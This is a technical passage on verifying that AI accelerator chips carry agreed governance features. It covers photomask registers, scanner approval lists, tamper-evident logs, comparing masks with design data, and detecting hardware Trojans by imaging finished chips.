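Using the wrong mask can ruin a large batch of wafers, so fabs have their own reasons to keep good records. SEMI's *Specification for Reticle and Pod Management (RPMS)* sets out how scanners, inspection machines and mask stores should identify each pod and mask, and report movements, inspections and use to a factory's central computer. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, first published the standard in 2001 and reapproved it in 2023.

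Fabs that process 300-millimetre wafers require the SEMI E109 standard on all equipment that handles masks, according to *Introduction to the SEMI E109 Standard*, a guide by the factory software maker PDF Solutions. Under the standard, the equipment sends messages that record where a mask is, which batch of wafers it is assigned to, when its pod locks and when the door opens. A verifier would want nearly all of this information, and the machines already produce it.

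Fabs also tie masks to recipes, the settings a machine uses to process a wafer. *Reticle specific compensations to meet production overlay requirements for 64 MB* (Rogoff, Hong and colleagues, 1994) describes a system in which the scanner reads a mask's barcode, looks up that mask's measured errors in size, rotation and position, and adjusts itself to compensate. If a cheat loaded a second mask with the same barcode, the scanner would apply the corrections meant for the first. The resulting layer might be slightly out of line with the others, though a careful cheat could measure the new mask and change the stored corrections.

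*Method and apparatus for tracking reticle history* (Haskins and Xia, 2007), a patent owned by the chip company AMD, describes a database in which each entry links a mask to the scanner that used it, the wafers it printed and the recipe settings. The database also stores cleanings, inspections and measurements of the finished wafers. With such records, an inspector could pick a wafer, look up which masks had printed it and check some of those masks in person.

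### Releasing a mask to a scanner

The central computer decides where masks go, so the verifier could control their use by adding a condition to the computer's decisions. *Method and apparatus for routing dispatching and routing reticles* describes a system in which the computer creates a transport job for the mask a scanner needs, then finds a pod and informs the scanner. Under two-party authorisation, the computer could complete the job only if both the host and the verifier had approved that mask for that scanner.

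GlobalFoundries already restricts masks to particular scanners. Kyaw and colleagues explain that its automated system could deliver both copies of a mask to the same scanner, leaving the others without one. They prevent this with "inhibits", software instructions that forbid a mask to run on a given machine. The inhibits restrict one copy to half of the scanners and the duplicate to the other half. Staff set up the plan in a system with "buddy check approval", which presumably means that a colleague must approve it. An agreement could give that second approval to the verifier and forbid any combination of mask and scanner unless both sides had accepted it.

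Requiring a person to approve every load would slow production, because expensive scanners would sit idle while waiting for masks. The host would also worry that the verifier might withhold approval to put pressure on it in an unrelated dispute. The parties could instead sign a list that allowed certain masks on certain scanners for, say, 30 days, and the computer would check each load against the list automatically. Adding a new mask or scanner would require both parties' signatures. If communications failed, the existing list could remain valid for a few more days.

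This arrangement stops unapproved masks only if the scanner enforces the list. The inhibits that Kyaw and colleagues describe are entries in the fab's own software, which the host could change. A stronger version would have the scanner check the signatures itself, which would require its manufacturer to modify it. Even then, a scanner that identified masks by their barcodes would accept an unapproved mask with a copied barcode, so the arrangement would still depend on fingerprints and on the checkpoint at the edge of the lithography area.

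The 2010 patent proposes putting the lock on the mask. It states that there was "no way at present to physically validate and secure the content" of a mask where a fab uses it. The existing safeguards it lists include having a security official escort the mask and splitting a chip's layers between two foundries so that neither has the whole design. The proposed mask would contain a film that stays opaque until it receives an electrical signal, sent only after validation. Detectors in the mask could also record each exposure, giving the verifier a log that did not pass through the fab's computer.

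The opaque film could stop an unauthorised person from using a registered mask, but it would not stop a host from making an ordinary mask without the film. The design is also a poor fit for EUV masks, because the film would probably block EUV light even when "open".

### Trusting logs that the host keeps

A verifier can't rely on the records that fabs now keep alone, because the host owns the computers and can delete an entry, invent one, or disconnect a scanner and run it separately. A hash chain like the one Bloom and colleagues propose would help detect deletions. Each scanner would sign an entry for every load and exposure and include the hash of the previous entry. The verifier would receive the latest hash every few minutes. If the host later removed a load from the record, the chain would no longer lead to the hash the verifier already held.

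The chain cannot show that an entry was true when the scanner made it. To rely on the entries, the verifier would need to trust the device that signs them, and both sides would have to inspect that device and seal it inside the scanner. Every scanner that could print the covered chips would need such a device, including any that the host described as broken or reserved for research.

The verifier could also compare the log with other evidence, such as camera footage of pods arriving at the scanner. An inspector could name a mask at random, ask to see it within the hour, and check its location and fingerprint against the log. *ML-enabled assured microelectronics manufacturing* (Jacob, Damoulakis and colleagues, 2021) proposes detecting swapped or added masks with measurements that fabs take during production. The method builds a three-dimensional image of the chip from those measurements and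 compares it with an image built from the design. This would be a useful check on the log if the verifier could trust the measuring machines.

A rival could learn from complete logs how many wafers the fab produced, how many it scrapped and which other customers it had. The host could keep the detailed entries and give the verifier only their hashes. The verifier would then choose a sample, and the host would reveal those entries. The host would have committed to every entry beforehand, so it could not rewrite the ones in the sample.

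### Witnessed destruction

When a mask is no longer needed, the verifier has to know that it cannot print again. Aarne and Petrie suggest a similar precaution for governed AI chips, with failed devices sent to a trusted facility for destruction. For masks, an inspector could check the fingerprint against the register, watch the plate being broken or its patterned film being stripped, and then close the entry.

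The fingerprint check must come before a mask is destroyed. Otherwise the host could destroy a worthless plate with a copied barcode and keep the real mask. Companies already have good reason to destroy old masks, which hold design secrets, so the host might not object to destroying them. It might want to keep some in case a customer reorders an old chip, and the inspector could seal those in a store.

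### A worked ledger

An invented example shows how the register would account for masks over time. An accelerator needs 80 masks, and its manufacturer makes the chip on two production lines, each with its own scanners. After some months, two masks are damaged. Later, the designer revises five of the chip's layers.

| Event | Masks added | Masks retired | In service afterwards | Evidence that closes the entry |
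|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set, for line A | 80 | 0 | 80 | Witnessed writing, with one committed pattern for each mask |
| Duplicate set, for line B | 80 | 0 | 160 | Same 80 patterns, new serial numbers and fingerprints, release to line B only |
| Two damaged masks replaced | 2 | 2 | 160 | Same patterns, damaged plates identified and destroyed |
| Revision of five layers, on both lines | 10 | 10 | 160 | Five newly agreed patterns, old plates destroyed or sealed |
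| Total | 172 | 12 | 160 | |

An inspector who knew only that the chip had 80 layers would find 92 extra masks, all of them legitimate. The register accounts for them by recording each mask's pattern and what happened to it. The 172 masks carry only 85 patterns, the original 80 and five revised ones. A mask with an 86th pattern would need an explanation, as would a third copy of a pattern when the two lines needed only two.

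The duplicates for line B are the easiest to reconcile, because the host declares the second line in advance, the verifier can see it, and the shop writes the masks from data that both sides have already accepted. But if the second line used a different model of scanner, the correction software might have to produce different mask data, and the register would then need another commitment for each layer.

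Damage is harder to plan for, since a fab that loses a mask wants another at once. It could move the duplicate from the other line, which would require a change to the signed list, or use a sealed spare if it had one. A host might falsely report damage to get an extra mask, but it would gain nothing if it had to surrender the old mask before using the replacement, so the verifier would not need to judge whether the damage was real. The replacement should have a new serial number so that the log shows which mask printed which wafers.

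The revision deserves the most attention because it is the only event in the example that introduces new patterns. A separate hash for each layer would confirm that 75 layers had not changed, so the experts could concentrate on the other five. They would still need to understand how those five connected to the rest.

Old and new masks would also be in service together for a time. Wafers spend months in the fab, and some would already carry the old version of one of the changed layers when the new masks arrived. The fab might have to finish those wafers with the old masks, and the register would show 170 masks in service instead of 160. The parties could agree on a list of the unfinished wafers and retire the ten old masks when the last wafer was done.

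The table omits the plates that the shop rejected. If four in five plates are good, which is Reita's upper figure, the shop would have to start 215 plates to get 172 good ones. The 43 rejects, more than three times the number of retired masks, would also need entries and witnessed destruction.

The exposure log allows a further check, because every finished wafer must have been printed with one mask for each of the 80 patterns in its version of the design. Suppose the fab finished 9,700 wafers in a period. The masks for each layer should together have printed at least that many, and usually more, since fabs scrap some wafers partway through and reprint some layers after mistakes. If the masks for one wiring layer had printed only 9,500 wafers, then at least 200 finished wafers, enough for about 13,000 large chips, must have received that layer from another source.

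A host could fill such a gap by printing the layer on dummy wafers with the registered mask, but this would take scanner time and use wafers, which the verifier could count. A complete undeclared set would leave no gap, because its wafers would never pass under a registered mask.

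## Comparing a mask with an agreed design

The example ledger accounted for 172 masks with 85 patterns, on the assumption that those patterns belonged to the agreed design. To confirm that they do, a verifier has to check that the pattern on each mask matches the mask data, that the mask data match the layout, and that the layout contains a working governance feature. A cheater needs only one of these claims to be false. Mask shops compare masks with their data every day, but nobody has a routine way to check whether a rival's layout contains a working governance feature.

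### Checking the plate against the mask data

The industry calls a single chip a die, so comparing two chips on the same mask is called die-to-die inspection, and comparing a mask with its data is called die-to-database inspection. Lasertec (2026), a Japanese maker of inspection machines, also describes single-die inspection, which looks for defects without any outside reference. Its new machine can run all three at once and finish a mask in as little as 22 minutes, but only for the 90-nanometre generation and older.

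Die-to-die inspection finds dust, scratches and random writing errors, but it would miss a circuit removed on purpose, because whoever removed it would remove it from every copy. It also needs at least two copies of the chip on the mask. A scanner can print at most 26 by 33 millimetres (858 square millimetres) at once. A large accelerator takes up about 800 square millimetres, so its masks have room for only one copy, and the verifier has to compare them with the design database.

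That comparison is harder because the shapes on a mask differ from the ideal shapes in the database. Fujimura explains in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Technology Faces A New Set Of Challenges* that nobody can make a perfectly square corner on a mask. A corner drawn square in the data may be rounded by 12 nanometres in one place and 14 in another, and an inspector can't tell whether the difference is a defect. Fabs mostly avoid the problem. The Teron SL machines that KLA sells them check masks for damage using the single-die and die-to-die methods. A verifier who wanted a database comparison might therefore have to make it at the mask shop.

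### Three pixels in five trillion

At fourfold magnification, the full field measures 104 by 132 millimetres on the mask. If the inspection machine divides it into pixels 50 nanometres on a side, the field contains about 5.5 trillion pixels. A connection between two wiring layers might be a hole 80 nanometres square on the mask. If someone cheating left out one such hole, the change would cover about three pixels.

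A machine that read a billion pixels a second would need about an hour and a half for each mask and more than six days for a set of 100. With 20-nanometre pixels, each mask would take nine and a half hours. Sampling would not save the verifier much time, because an inspection of a random 1% of the mask has only a 1% chance of including a single missing hole. Harry Levinson, a lithography consultant on the same Semiconductor Engineering panel as Fujimura, calls inspection and repair the biggest bottleneck in producing a mask. A separate check would therefore compete for scarce machine time, and witnessing the inspection the shop already does would take less of it.

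The machines are sensitive enough to find a missing connection. Chipmakers want to know about any mask defect that changes the size of a printed feature by 10% or more. *Actinic patterned mask defect inspection for EUV lithography* (Miyai, Kohyama and colleagues, Lasertec, 2019) shows a machine detecting flaws smaller than 20 nanometres at the edge of an 80-nanometre hole. On full masks, the machine also found partly blocked holes, and a missing hole should be easier to see.

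False alarms are a bigger difficulty. At one per billion pixels, a single mask would produce about 5,500 false alarms. Glen Scheid, who manages mask operations at Micron, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Curvilinear Masks Push The Limits Of Inspection And Metrology* that mask shops need software to sort such alarms without too much human labour. A host could set that software to dismiss alarms at one spot, or make the inspection machine less sensitive there, so the verifier would have to control the settings as well as watch the inspection.

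One precaution would be to include test masks with deliberate alterations and check whether the machine detects the changes. The host should not know which masks are the tests.

### What EUV light changes

Mask shops at first inspected EUV masks with machines that were built for older masks and use deep ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of around 193 nanometres. Miyai and colleagues compare this to inspecting an older mask with infrared light. They photographed an EUV mask with lines 75 nanometres wide, one of which had a 32-nanometre flaw in its edge. Lasertec's ACTIS A150, which uses EUV light, showed both the lines and the flaw, while the deep-ultraviolet machine showed neither. Lasertec sells the A150, but *EUV mask inspection technologies with actinic tool for DRAM and logic lithography* (2024) also found that the EUV machine improved resolution 4.7 times.

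Sharper images matter most for masks with a single copy of the chip. *Applicability of e-beam mask inspection to EUV mask production*, an older study, warned that deep-ultraviolet machines might be unable to inspect such masks because database comparison needs such high resolution. According to *Actinic pattern mask inspection for high-NA EUV lithography*, the EUV machine can inspect them and compare them with the database.

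Deep-ultraviolet inspection has also improved. *Realize 193nm inspection for EUV mask* (Ku, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) reports that KLA's Teron 640e meets production requirements for advanced EUV masks, partly by using deep learning to separate weak signals from noise. Specialists surveyed in 2023 expected the share of EUV masks inspected with EUV light to rise from 30% that year to 63% in 2026 (Fujimura and Willis, 2024, *12th eBeam initiative survey*). A verifier would have reason to prefer EUV light even where deep ultraviolet was good enough for production, because somebody could train a deep-learning system to overlook a certain kind of difference, and this would be very hard to discover by reading its code.

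EUV masks also have a mirror beneath the pattern, which older masks lack. A bump or pit in this mirror can spoil the printed image even when the pattern is perfect. Miyai and colleagues show a bump two nanometres high and 200 nanometres wide that was visible in EUV light but not in deep ultraviolet. Such bumps are accidents of manufacturing, and it would be difficult to place one exactly under a chosen connection. But a verifier with only a deep-ultraviolet machine could not rule out that someone had.

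The pellicle also limits how a verifier can inspect an EUV mask. EUV pellicles are silicon films less than 50 nanometres thick that let EUV light through but block deep ultraviolet. Visible light also passes through, but its wavelength is too long to show the small defects. Once the pellicle is on, the verifier therefore needs an EUV machine or has to ask the host to take the film off. Inspecting through the film is better, because a technician would normally have to remove it to alter the pattern afterwards.

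Many EUV masks have no pellicle (protective film). Levinson says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations As Key* (2025) that pellicles absorb too much light and slow down very expensive scanners. Bare masks are easy to inspect, but they need more cleaning and therefore more frequent pattern checks.

The next generation of scanners, called high-NA EUV, collects light from a wider range of angles to print finer detail. It will also print smaller mask defects, and Levinson doubts that today's inspection methods will be able to find them. The mask's mirror reflects poorly at the steep angles that carry the finest detail, so better optics would still produce a faint image. Electron beams give sharper images but are slow, and using many beams at once makes the returning signals hard to separate. These limits matter more to chipmakers than to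 a verifier, who is looking for missing circuits and can ignore a slightly rough edge.

### Why a mask does not look like its layout

Even if the plate matches the mask data perfectly, the mask data differs from the layout almost everywhere. The features are close to the smallest the scanner's optics can resolve, so the light blurs them. Corners print round, lines print short, and each shape affects its neighbours.

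Optical proximity correction compensates for this. Software simulates how the layout would print, moves the edges of the shapes to reduce the errors, and repeats until the result is good enough. It also adds assist features, which are bars too narrow to print that make nearby shapes print more reliably. A mask therefore contains many shapes that appear neither in the layout nor on the chip.

Inverse lithography starts from the pattern wanted on the wafer and calculates what mask would produce it. *A Morphological Approach to Inverse Lithography* (Bellaard, Smets and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions a mask must meet to be manufacturable. Every point must be either exposed or not, and both the shapes and the gaps between them must have a minimum width. Within those limits, the software can produce almost any shape, and the best masks often have many curves. Some chipmakers already use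 this method for the most difficult parts of a chip and conventional correction for the rest.

Yang (2026), in *Pushing the Limits of Inverse Lithography with Generative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a simplified formula for the brightness of the light that reaches the wafer:

I = Σ αᵢ |M ⊗ hᵢ|²

M is the mask, each hᵢ describes one way the optics blur it, and αᵢ is the weight of that blur. ⊗ means applying the blur across the whole mask. The resist then turns the resulting brightness I into a pattern of ones and zeros, where a point counts as exposed only where I exceeds a threshold.

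The blur removes fine detail, and the threshold removes every difference in brightness that doesn't cross it, so many different masks can print the same layer. For example, software by Bellaard and colleagues produced masks that shops could make and that printed almost as well as differently shaped masks designed without manufacturing limits.

The software's choice of mask depends partly on where it starts, because it improves a mask in small steps and may stop at one that no small step can improve, even though a better one exists. Yang, who works at the chip company Nvidia, takes advantage of this by having a generative model propose several masks for the same layout, starting from random numbers. The software briefly refines each one, simulates what it would print and keeps the best. A second run with different random numbers could well produce a different mask that is also correct.

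So a verifier can't reject a mask because it differs from the layout, or because another program would have produced something else.

### Repeating the conversion

Repeating the conversion on a trusted computer, as in the registration scheme, would check the mask data against the layout. If the host had recorded the software version, every setting and the random numbers, the result should be nearly identical to the original mask data. Small differences might remain because converting curves into short straight lines can degrade the original shapes, as Semiconductor Engineering's *A New Fracture Engine For Curvilinear Masks And MULTIGON Mask Data* points out.

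Chip revisions make the record harder to keep. Germain Fenger of the design-software company Synopsys says the industry is looking at ways to recompute only what has changed when a shop remakes a mask. The data for one mask could then come from several runs, perhaps months apart and with different software versions, and the host would have to keep the materials for every run.

Repeating the conversion exposes secrets of both the chip designer and the fab, because the software needs the designer's layout and a model of how the fab's process behaves. Larry Melvin, also of Synopsys, says these models must be accurate to less than a nanometre, according to Gianfagna (2026), *Synopsys Explores AI/ML Impact on Mask Synthesis at SPIE 2026*, an account of an industry panel. The panel also discussed how sensitive fabs are about the manufacturing data that go into such models.

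The verifier would also have to trust the conversion software, which may contain millions of lines of code. If someone had altered the software to recognise the governance circuit and leave out one connection, it would leave out the same connection when the conversion was repeated, so the two results would match even though both were wrong.

### Simulating what the mask prints

Alternatively, the verifier could ignore how the host produced the mask, use the mask data to simulate what the mask would print, and compare the result with the layout. Where double patterning divides a layer among several masks, the verifier would simulate each mask and combine the results before comparing. One simulation takes much less computing than correction, which requires many, so the verifier could probably check the whole mask instead of random regions.

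Engineers measure the match by edge placement error, the distance between where an edge should be and where it prints. Yang counts an error above three nanometres as a violation. A verifier could accept much larger errors, because a connection 20 nanometres wide that is missing from the chip produces an error of the full 20 nanometres, which even a fairly crude simulation would reveal. The verifier could write that simulation without the fab's confidential model or the host's software.

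That makes simulation the better choice for a suspicious verifier, although it still requires access to the layout and the mask data. Simulation also has a weakness that a repeated conversion lacks. A cheat could draw a very thin connection that appears intact in a crude simulation but breaks when the fab prints it with slightly more or less light. Chipmakers already simulate a range of exposure and focus settings to see how far a printed edge might move. The verifier could do the same and examine any part of the governance feature that came close to failing. This would work only if the fab's real settings stayed within that range, which the verifier cannot confirm from the mask.

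The verifier could also start from an image of the plate, simulate what the plate would print, and compare the result directly with the layout. This would test the plate and the mask data together, and it would catch a change that someone made to the plate after the first inspection. An EUV inspection machine uses the same wavelength as the scanner, so its image contains much of the information the simulation needs. But the machine's optics differ from the scanner's, so someone would have to show that the simulation was accurate enough.

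The host's employees are another source of evidence. An interviewee with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people at a chip company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's masks. The software requires approvals, several people sign off on the change, and engineers test the resulting chips for anomalies. Inspectors could interview some of these people separately and compare their accounts with the records. But a government could choose the staff and punish anyone who talked.

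### Establishing that the feature works

A mask that perfectly matches the agreed layout gives little assurance if that layout contains a back door. Experts would have to check each new design and revision for back doors, starting with the list of gates and connections that software can recover from the layout. Design companies routinely recover this list before sending a chip to be made, to confirm that the layout implements the intended circuit. The experts could then test the governance circuit by simulation, or try to prove mathematically that it always blocks a forbidden operation. They could also build a working copy of the circuit from programmable chips. Baker and colleagues report a warning that emulating AI chips costs about 10,000 times as much as using the real ones and is practical only at very small scales. A governance circuit might be small enough for emulation to be practical.

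They would also need to examine whatever the feature is supposed to control. Suppose the feature blocks a chip's high-speed links unless the chip has a valid licence. The licence circuit could work correctly while a second path to the links, perhaps labelled as a test connection, bypassed it. To prove that no such path exists, they would have to trace every route to the links, and some routes may run through the parts of the chip that the designer most wants to keep secret.

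Scher and Thiergart propose inspections during development, which would let the experts ask for a simpler circuit. A governance feature with few connections to the rest of the chip would be far easier to verify than one spread throughout it, and the parties could make such a design a condition of approval.

### What masks cannot show

Some ways of defeating a governance feature leave every mask exactly as agreed.

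| Not on the masks | How it could defeat the feature | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | A false version always reports that the chip is complying | Firmware read from sampled chips |
| Firmware signing key | The host approves its own false version after inspection | Shared control of the key |
| Keys inside each chip | A copied key lets another device pose as an approved chip | Witnessed loading of keys |
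| Fuses | One setting turns the feature off or leaves a test port open | Electrical readings from finished chips |
| Doping, etching and exposure settings | A transistor or connection fails even though its pattern is correct | Process records and electrical tests |
| Packaging | Another chip in the package supplies a false signal | Examination of finished packages |

Masks can contain some software. Designers often build the first instructions a chip runs into read-only memory, where the pattern of connections represents the ones and zeros. An inspector could read those instructions from the layout and check that they reject unsigned firmware. But whoever held the signing key could still sign harmful firmware later.

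The individual keys can't be on the masks because every chip printed from the same masks would then have the same key. Somebody has to load a different key into each chip, or each chip has to generate its own. Fuse settings that vary from chip to chip can't be on the masks either. Manufacturers use fuses to switch off faulty parts of a chip so that they can still sell it, and chips of the same large accelerator design may therefore legitimately leave the factory with many different settings.

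Only some changes to doping are visible on the masks. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, by Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, shows that swapping the type of impurity in a few transistors can sabotage a circuit without altering its wiring. That change would appear on the masks that control where the impurities go, so the verifier must check those as well as the wiring masks. The paper also cites earlier work that changed the concentration of impurities to make a chip age faster. A fab controls concentration through machine settings, so this change might not appear on any mask.

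### Comparing designs without revealing them

The parties could put the layout, the mask image and the comparison program on a sealed machine that had no outside connections and that neither party could open alone. They would destroy its memory after each session. This would protect the design if the machine worked as intended. But the host would worry about a hidden transmitter, and the verifier about a program that always reported a match. Both would need to inspect the machine, including its processors, so they would again face the problem of checking a chip, though on a smaller scale.

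Reporting only "pass" or "fail" would reveal very little about the design. But real masks always differ slightly from their data, so a mask made from the agreed design could fail, and nobody could tell from the result whether the cause was a speck of dust or a missing circuit. The host could reveal a small area around each discrepancy, but with enough false alarms, the verifier would learn a good deal about the chip. Looser tolerances would reduce false alarms but make cheating easier.

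Inspecting only the governance block would keep most of the chip secret and be much faster. A block occupying one square millimetre of the chip would cover 16 square millimetres of the mask, or 6.4 billion pixels, which a machine reading a billion pixels a second could scan in under seven seconds. The verifier would have to see somewhat more than the block, because correction software takes neighbouring shapes into account. *MaskOpt* (Hu, Zhuang et al., 2025) found that AI models needed those surroundings to generate masks accurately. The check would also have the same weakness as scanning a security module alone, because a host could cut the block's power, clock signal or connections just outside the inspected area.

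## Tests that compare manufactured chips with their design files

A host can hide an undeclared mask set, but the chips made with it are useless until they leave the factory. An inspector who obtains one of those chips can compare its circuitry with the agreed layout without knowing anything about the masks. Researchers have tried this kind of comparison on real chips, but they were looking for hardware Trojans, and the chips were far smaller and simpler than an AI accelerator.

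### Forty planted changes

For *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2022), Puschner, Moos and colleagues split into a red team that planted changes and a blue team that tried to find them. They used four chips, made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, that Moos had designed during doctoral research. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023), the red team could not add Trojans to chips that already existed, so it altered the design files instead. The chips then differed from their files just as if a factory had tampered with them.

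The logic on these chips consists of standard cells, ready-made blocks that each perform a simple operation, with inactive filler cells in the gaps. The red team changed ten randomly chosen cells in each file. It replaced four logic cells with filler, so the chip appeared to contain additions, and swapped the other six for different logic cells of the same size. In total, it changed 40 of the 3.4 million cells, or about one in 85,000.

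The blue team did not know where the changes were. Because standard cells lie at the bottom of a chip, the team could reach them from the back without removing the wiring. It milled away silicon, etched the surface with choline hydroxide and photographed the exposed cells with a scanning electron microscope. Software stitched the overlapping images together and laid the design file over the combined image. The stitching had slightly distorted the image, so the software also had to correct the perspective to line up the cells.

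The software then examined each cell. Logic cells have electrical contacts, which show up as bright dots, so dots in a supposed filler cell indicated that logic had been added. To find swapped cells, the software compared each cell with a reference image of the same cell type from the same chip and flagged any that looked different.

| Process generation | Cells examined | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | Changes missed | Unaltered cells flagged | Microscope time |
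|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 0 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 0 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 0 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 3 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip, which also produced most of the 517 false alarms. Dirt contributed to these errors, because a speck of dust or a hair can cover a whole row of cells on that chip. The researchers expected a clean room, a microscope designed for chips and better software to improve the results.

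Finding all six replaced cells is a good result, but six is a small sample. A method that missed 39% of replaced cells would still find all six about one time in 20. Pooling the 18 replacements on the three older chips lowers that miss rate from 39% to about 15%, which is still high enough to be useful to a cheater.

The trial is more encouraging about secrecy, because it suggests that a host might be able to withhold the wiring and the names of the cells. The dataset the researchers published, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, includes only the outline of each cell and an anonymous label for its type, which is enough to repeat the comparison. But if the host withheld the rest, the verifier would learn only that cells with the same label looked alike, not what they did.

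### What has changed since 2022

The trial left open whether the 28-nanometre results were poor because the images were noisy or because the cells looked too similar. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images to find out. They built each reference from up to 50 examples of a cell instead of one, which averaged out much of the noise. Their software found all six replaced cells on every chip, including the three that the blue team had missed. At 28 nanometres, it also cut the false alarms for replaced cells from 343 to 91.

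It did much worse on the 65-nanometre chip, where it flagged more than 5,000 unaltered cells because it misclassified bright flaws in the images as contacts. The older software had flagged six. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods, since they fail for different reasons.

They also found that some substitutions escape this kind of imaging. Designers can guard against those by accepting a few restrictions on how they build the chip, which increased the area of a 28-nanometre test design by only 0.013%. Parties to an agreement could include such restrictions in the rules for agreed designs.

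Dorschel and colleagues conclude that better microscopes alone won't solve the problem, because different cells look more alike as they shrink. They expect the trend to continue in more advanced generations, though they base this on four chips, only one of them at 28 nanometres. If they are right, leading accelerators will be harder to verify than the chips they tested, since those accelerators are several generations more advanced.

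Large chips are also slow to check. The blue team spent 36 hours imaging 0.96 square millimetres of the 28-nanometre chip. At that rate, imaging an accelerator of 800 square millimetres would take one microscope about three and a half years. The check for replaced cells would raise about 285,000 false alarms at the 2022 rate, or 76,000 at the improved one. At ten seconds each, a person would need more than 200 hours to review the 76,000. An accelerator's cells are also smaller than those on the test chip, so there would be more of them to check.

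### A missing block and a disabled one

Omitting a whole governance block would be far easier to detect than any of the planted changes. The 28-nanometre chip has about 1.5 million cells per square millimetre. If a host left out a one-square-millimetre block, about 1.5 million cells would be missing or wrong, all in one place, and inspectors would know from the layout where to look. Software that missed half of those cells would still clearly show the omission.

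Inspectors might not need an electron microscope. Halfacree, in *Researchers Spot Silicon-Level Hardware Trojans in Chips*, mentions a technique by the engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang that uses infrared light, which passes through silicon, to look inside a packaged chip. The technique lacks the resolution to check individual cells, but a block of a million cells is a much larger target. If it worked on an accelerator's package, inspectors could check many chips and return them undamaged. An electrical test should also show that the block is missing, because a chip without it could not respond to a request that depended on the block.

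A host could fill the space with other circuitry that looked similar in a blurred image. An electron microscope would probably reveal the substitution, since so many cells would differ from the layout. The host therefore has good reason to leave the block in place and change as little as possible.

One changed gate or broken wire can disable a governance feature. The best guide to how well tests detect changed gates is the 2022 results at 28 nanometres, where the blue team found only half of the replaced cells. The team would not have found a broken wire, because it imaged only the layer beneath the wiring. The decoy security module that Baker and colleagues warn about would have shown no defects in the team's images.

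Electrical tests are cheap enough to run on every sampled chip, and Dorschel and colleagues recommend them as a routine measure. But they warn that a change can pass such tests if it takes effect only under rare conditions. A host that knew the agreed tests could design the change to pass them. Inspectors have to see the wiring to catch a subtle change in it, either by watching the fab build it or by taking finished chips apart.

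### Checking wafers before the next layer covers them

A microscope can photograph each layer during production without damaging the wafer. A patent by Jacob and colleagues, which the University of Southern California applied for in 2021, uses these images to detect swapped or added masks. Software reverses the optical corrections, and a neural network lists the type and position of every logic cell for comparison with the design file. The method also builds a three-dimensional image, in which a broken connection between layers should stand out.

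An ordinary electron microscope photographs a square 10 micrometres on a side in about a second. Jacob and colleagues estimate that at that speed, one layer of a chip three centimetres square, slightly larger than a scanner can print at once, would take 104 days. In their estimate, three changes would reduce this to 5.2 hours. Most of the gain comes from a microscope with 91 parallel beams, which they count as a 90-fold improvement. A neural network that sharpens coarse images makes the process another four times faster. Leaving a quarter of the layer unscanned and having a network fill in the gaps cuts the remaining time by a quarter.

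Filling in gaps is unsuitable for detecting deliberate changes to a chip, because the network predicts what is normally there. It would show a broken wire in the unscanned quarter as intact. Sharpening has the same problem to a lesser degree, because the added detail is partly a guess. A cautious verifier would use only the parallel beams, which would take about 28 hours per layer.

Even that may be optimistic, because the microscope in the 2022 trial took 4.5 to 18 seconds to cover the area that Jacob and colleagues allow one second for in their patent. The settings and equipment probably differed, but the trial's times come from an experiment, whereas Jacob and colleagues calculated theirs.

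A complete comparison would cost extra, even though the patent also claims that the check would add no cost because fabs already share measurements with their customers. By the patent's figures, an ordinary microscope needs 11.5 days to image one square centimetre, so routine measurements must leave most of each wafer unexamined. The verifier would have to pay for more microscopes, and the host would have to accept them on its production line.

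Imaging during production is also vulnerable to wafer swaps between inspections, a weakness that Leobandung (2021) tries to fix in *Secure Inspection And Marking Of Semiconductor Wafers For Trusted Manufacturing Thereof*. Once the fab prints the next layer, inspectors can't re-examine the previous one without damaging the wafer. An attacker could replace a wafer that had passed inspection with one that had an altered layer, then use the genuine mask to print the next layer on the replacement. The inspectors would see only the correct new layer.

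Leobandung's patent application, filed by IBM, proposes marking each wafer when it passes. A trusted machine would implant a chemically inert substance at chosen points in the back of the wafer and record the position, depth and substance. When the wafer returned after a later step, the machine would check for the marks, which a substitute would not have.

Under an agreement between states, the verifier would have to run this station inside the fab or close to it. Wafers would leave the line for inspection dozens of times, and inspecting one layer of a single chip takes 28 hours, so inspectors could examine only a few chips on a few wafers. The marks could still protect the wafers that inspectors had chosen, but would not help with wafers that the host never sent to the station.

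Both documents describe methods that someone could build, but neither reports a test like the 2022 trial, in which people looked for changes without knowing the answers and then counted how many they had missed.

### Taking finished chips apart

A finished chip can leave the host country, so a laboratory the verifier trusts can examine it with its own microscopes, away from the host's computers and staff. The examination involves delayering the chip, which destroys it.

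At 28 hours per layer, one multi-beam microscope would need about 116 days to photograph a hundred layers. Baker and colleagues suggest photographing the layers in parallel. With a hundred microscopes and one copy of the chip for each layer, this would take little more than a day, plus sample preparation. They add that a laboratory needs several copies of each layer to separate real differences from noise, and could photograph those in parallel too. It might also slice each chip vertically so that several microscopes could share one layer.

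If each layer needed three copies, the laboratory would destroy 300 chips to obtain one complete picture. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, the chips would cost $9 million, not including the microscopes and their operators. A government could afford this for an important design, but probably not for every batch.

Spreading the work over many chips also weakens the evidence. The combined picture represents a real chip only if all the samples came from the same masks. If the host had altered a wiring layer in only some of its chips, the laboratory would detect the change only if it happened to grind one of those chips down to that layer. The single-layer method from the 2022 trial avoids this problem because one chip gives a complete picture of the cells, but it leaves out the wiring.

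Baker and colleagues' other shortcut, scanning only the security module, would cut most of the scanning time. Scanning one square millimetre of one layer takes 2.8 hours at the speed the patent assumes for an ordinary microscope. A hundred layers of that size would take less than 12 days on one machine, and the laboratory could scan them all on a single chip if it managed to preserve each layer in turn. Tracing the module's connections to rule out a decoy would take additional time.

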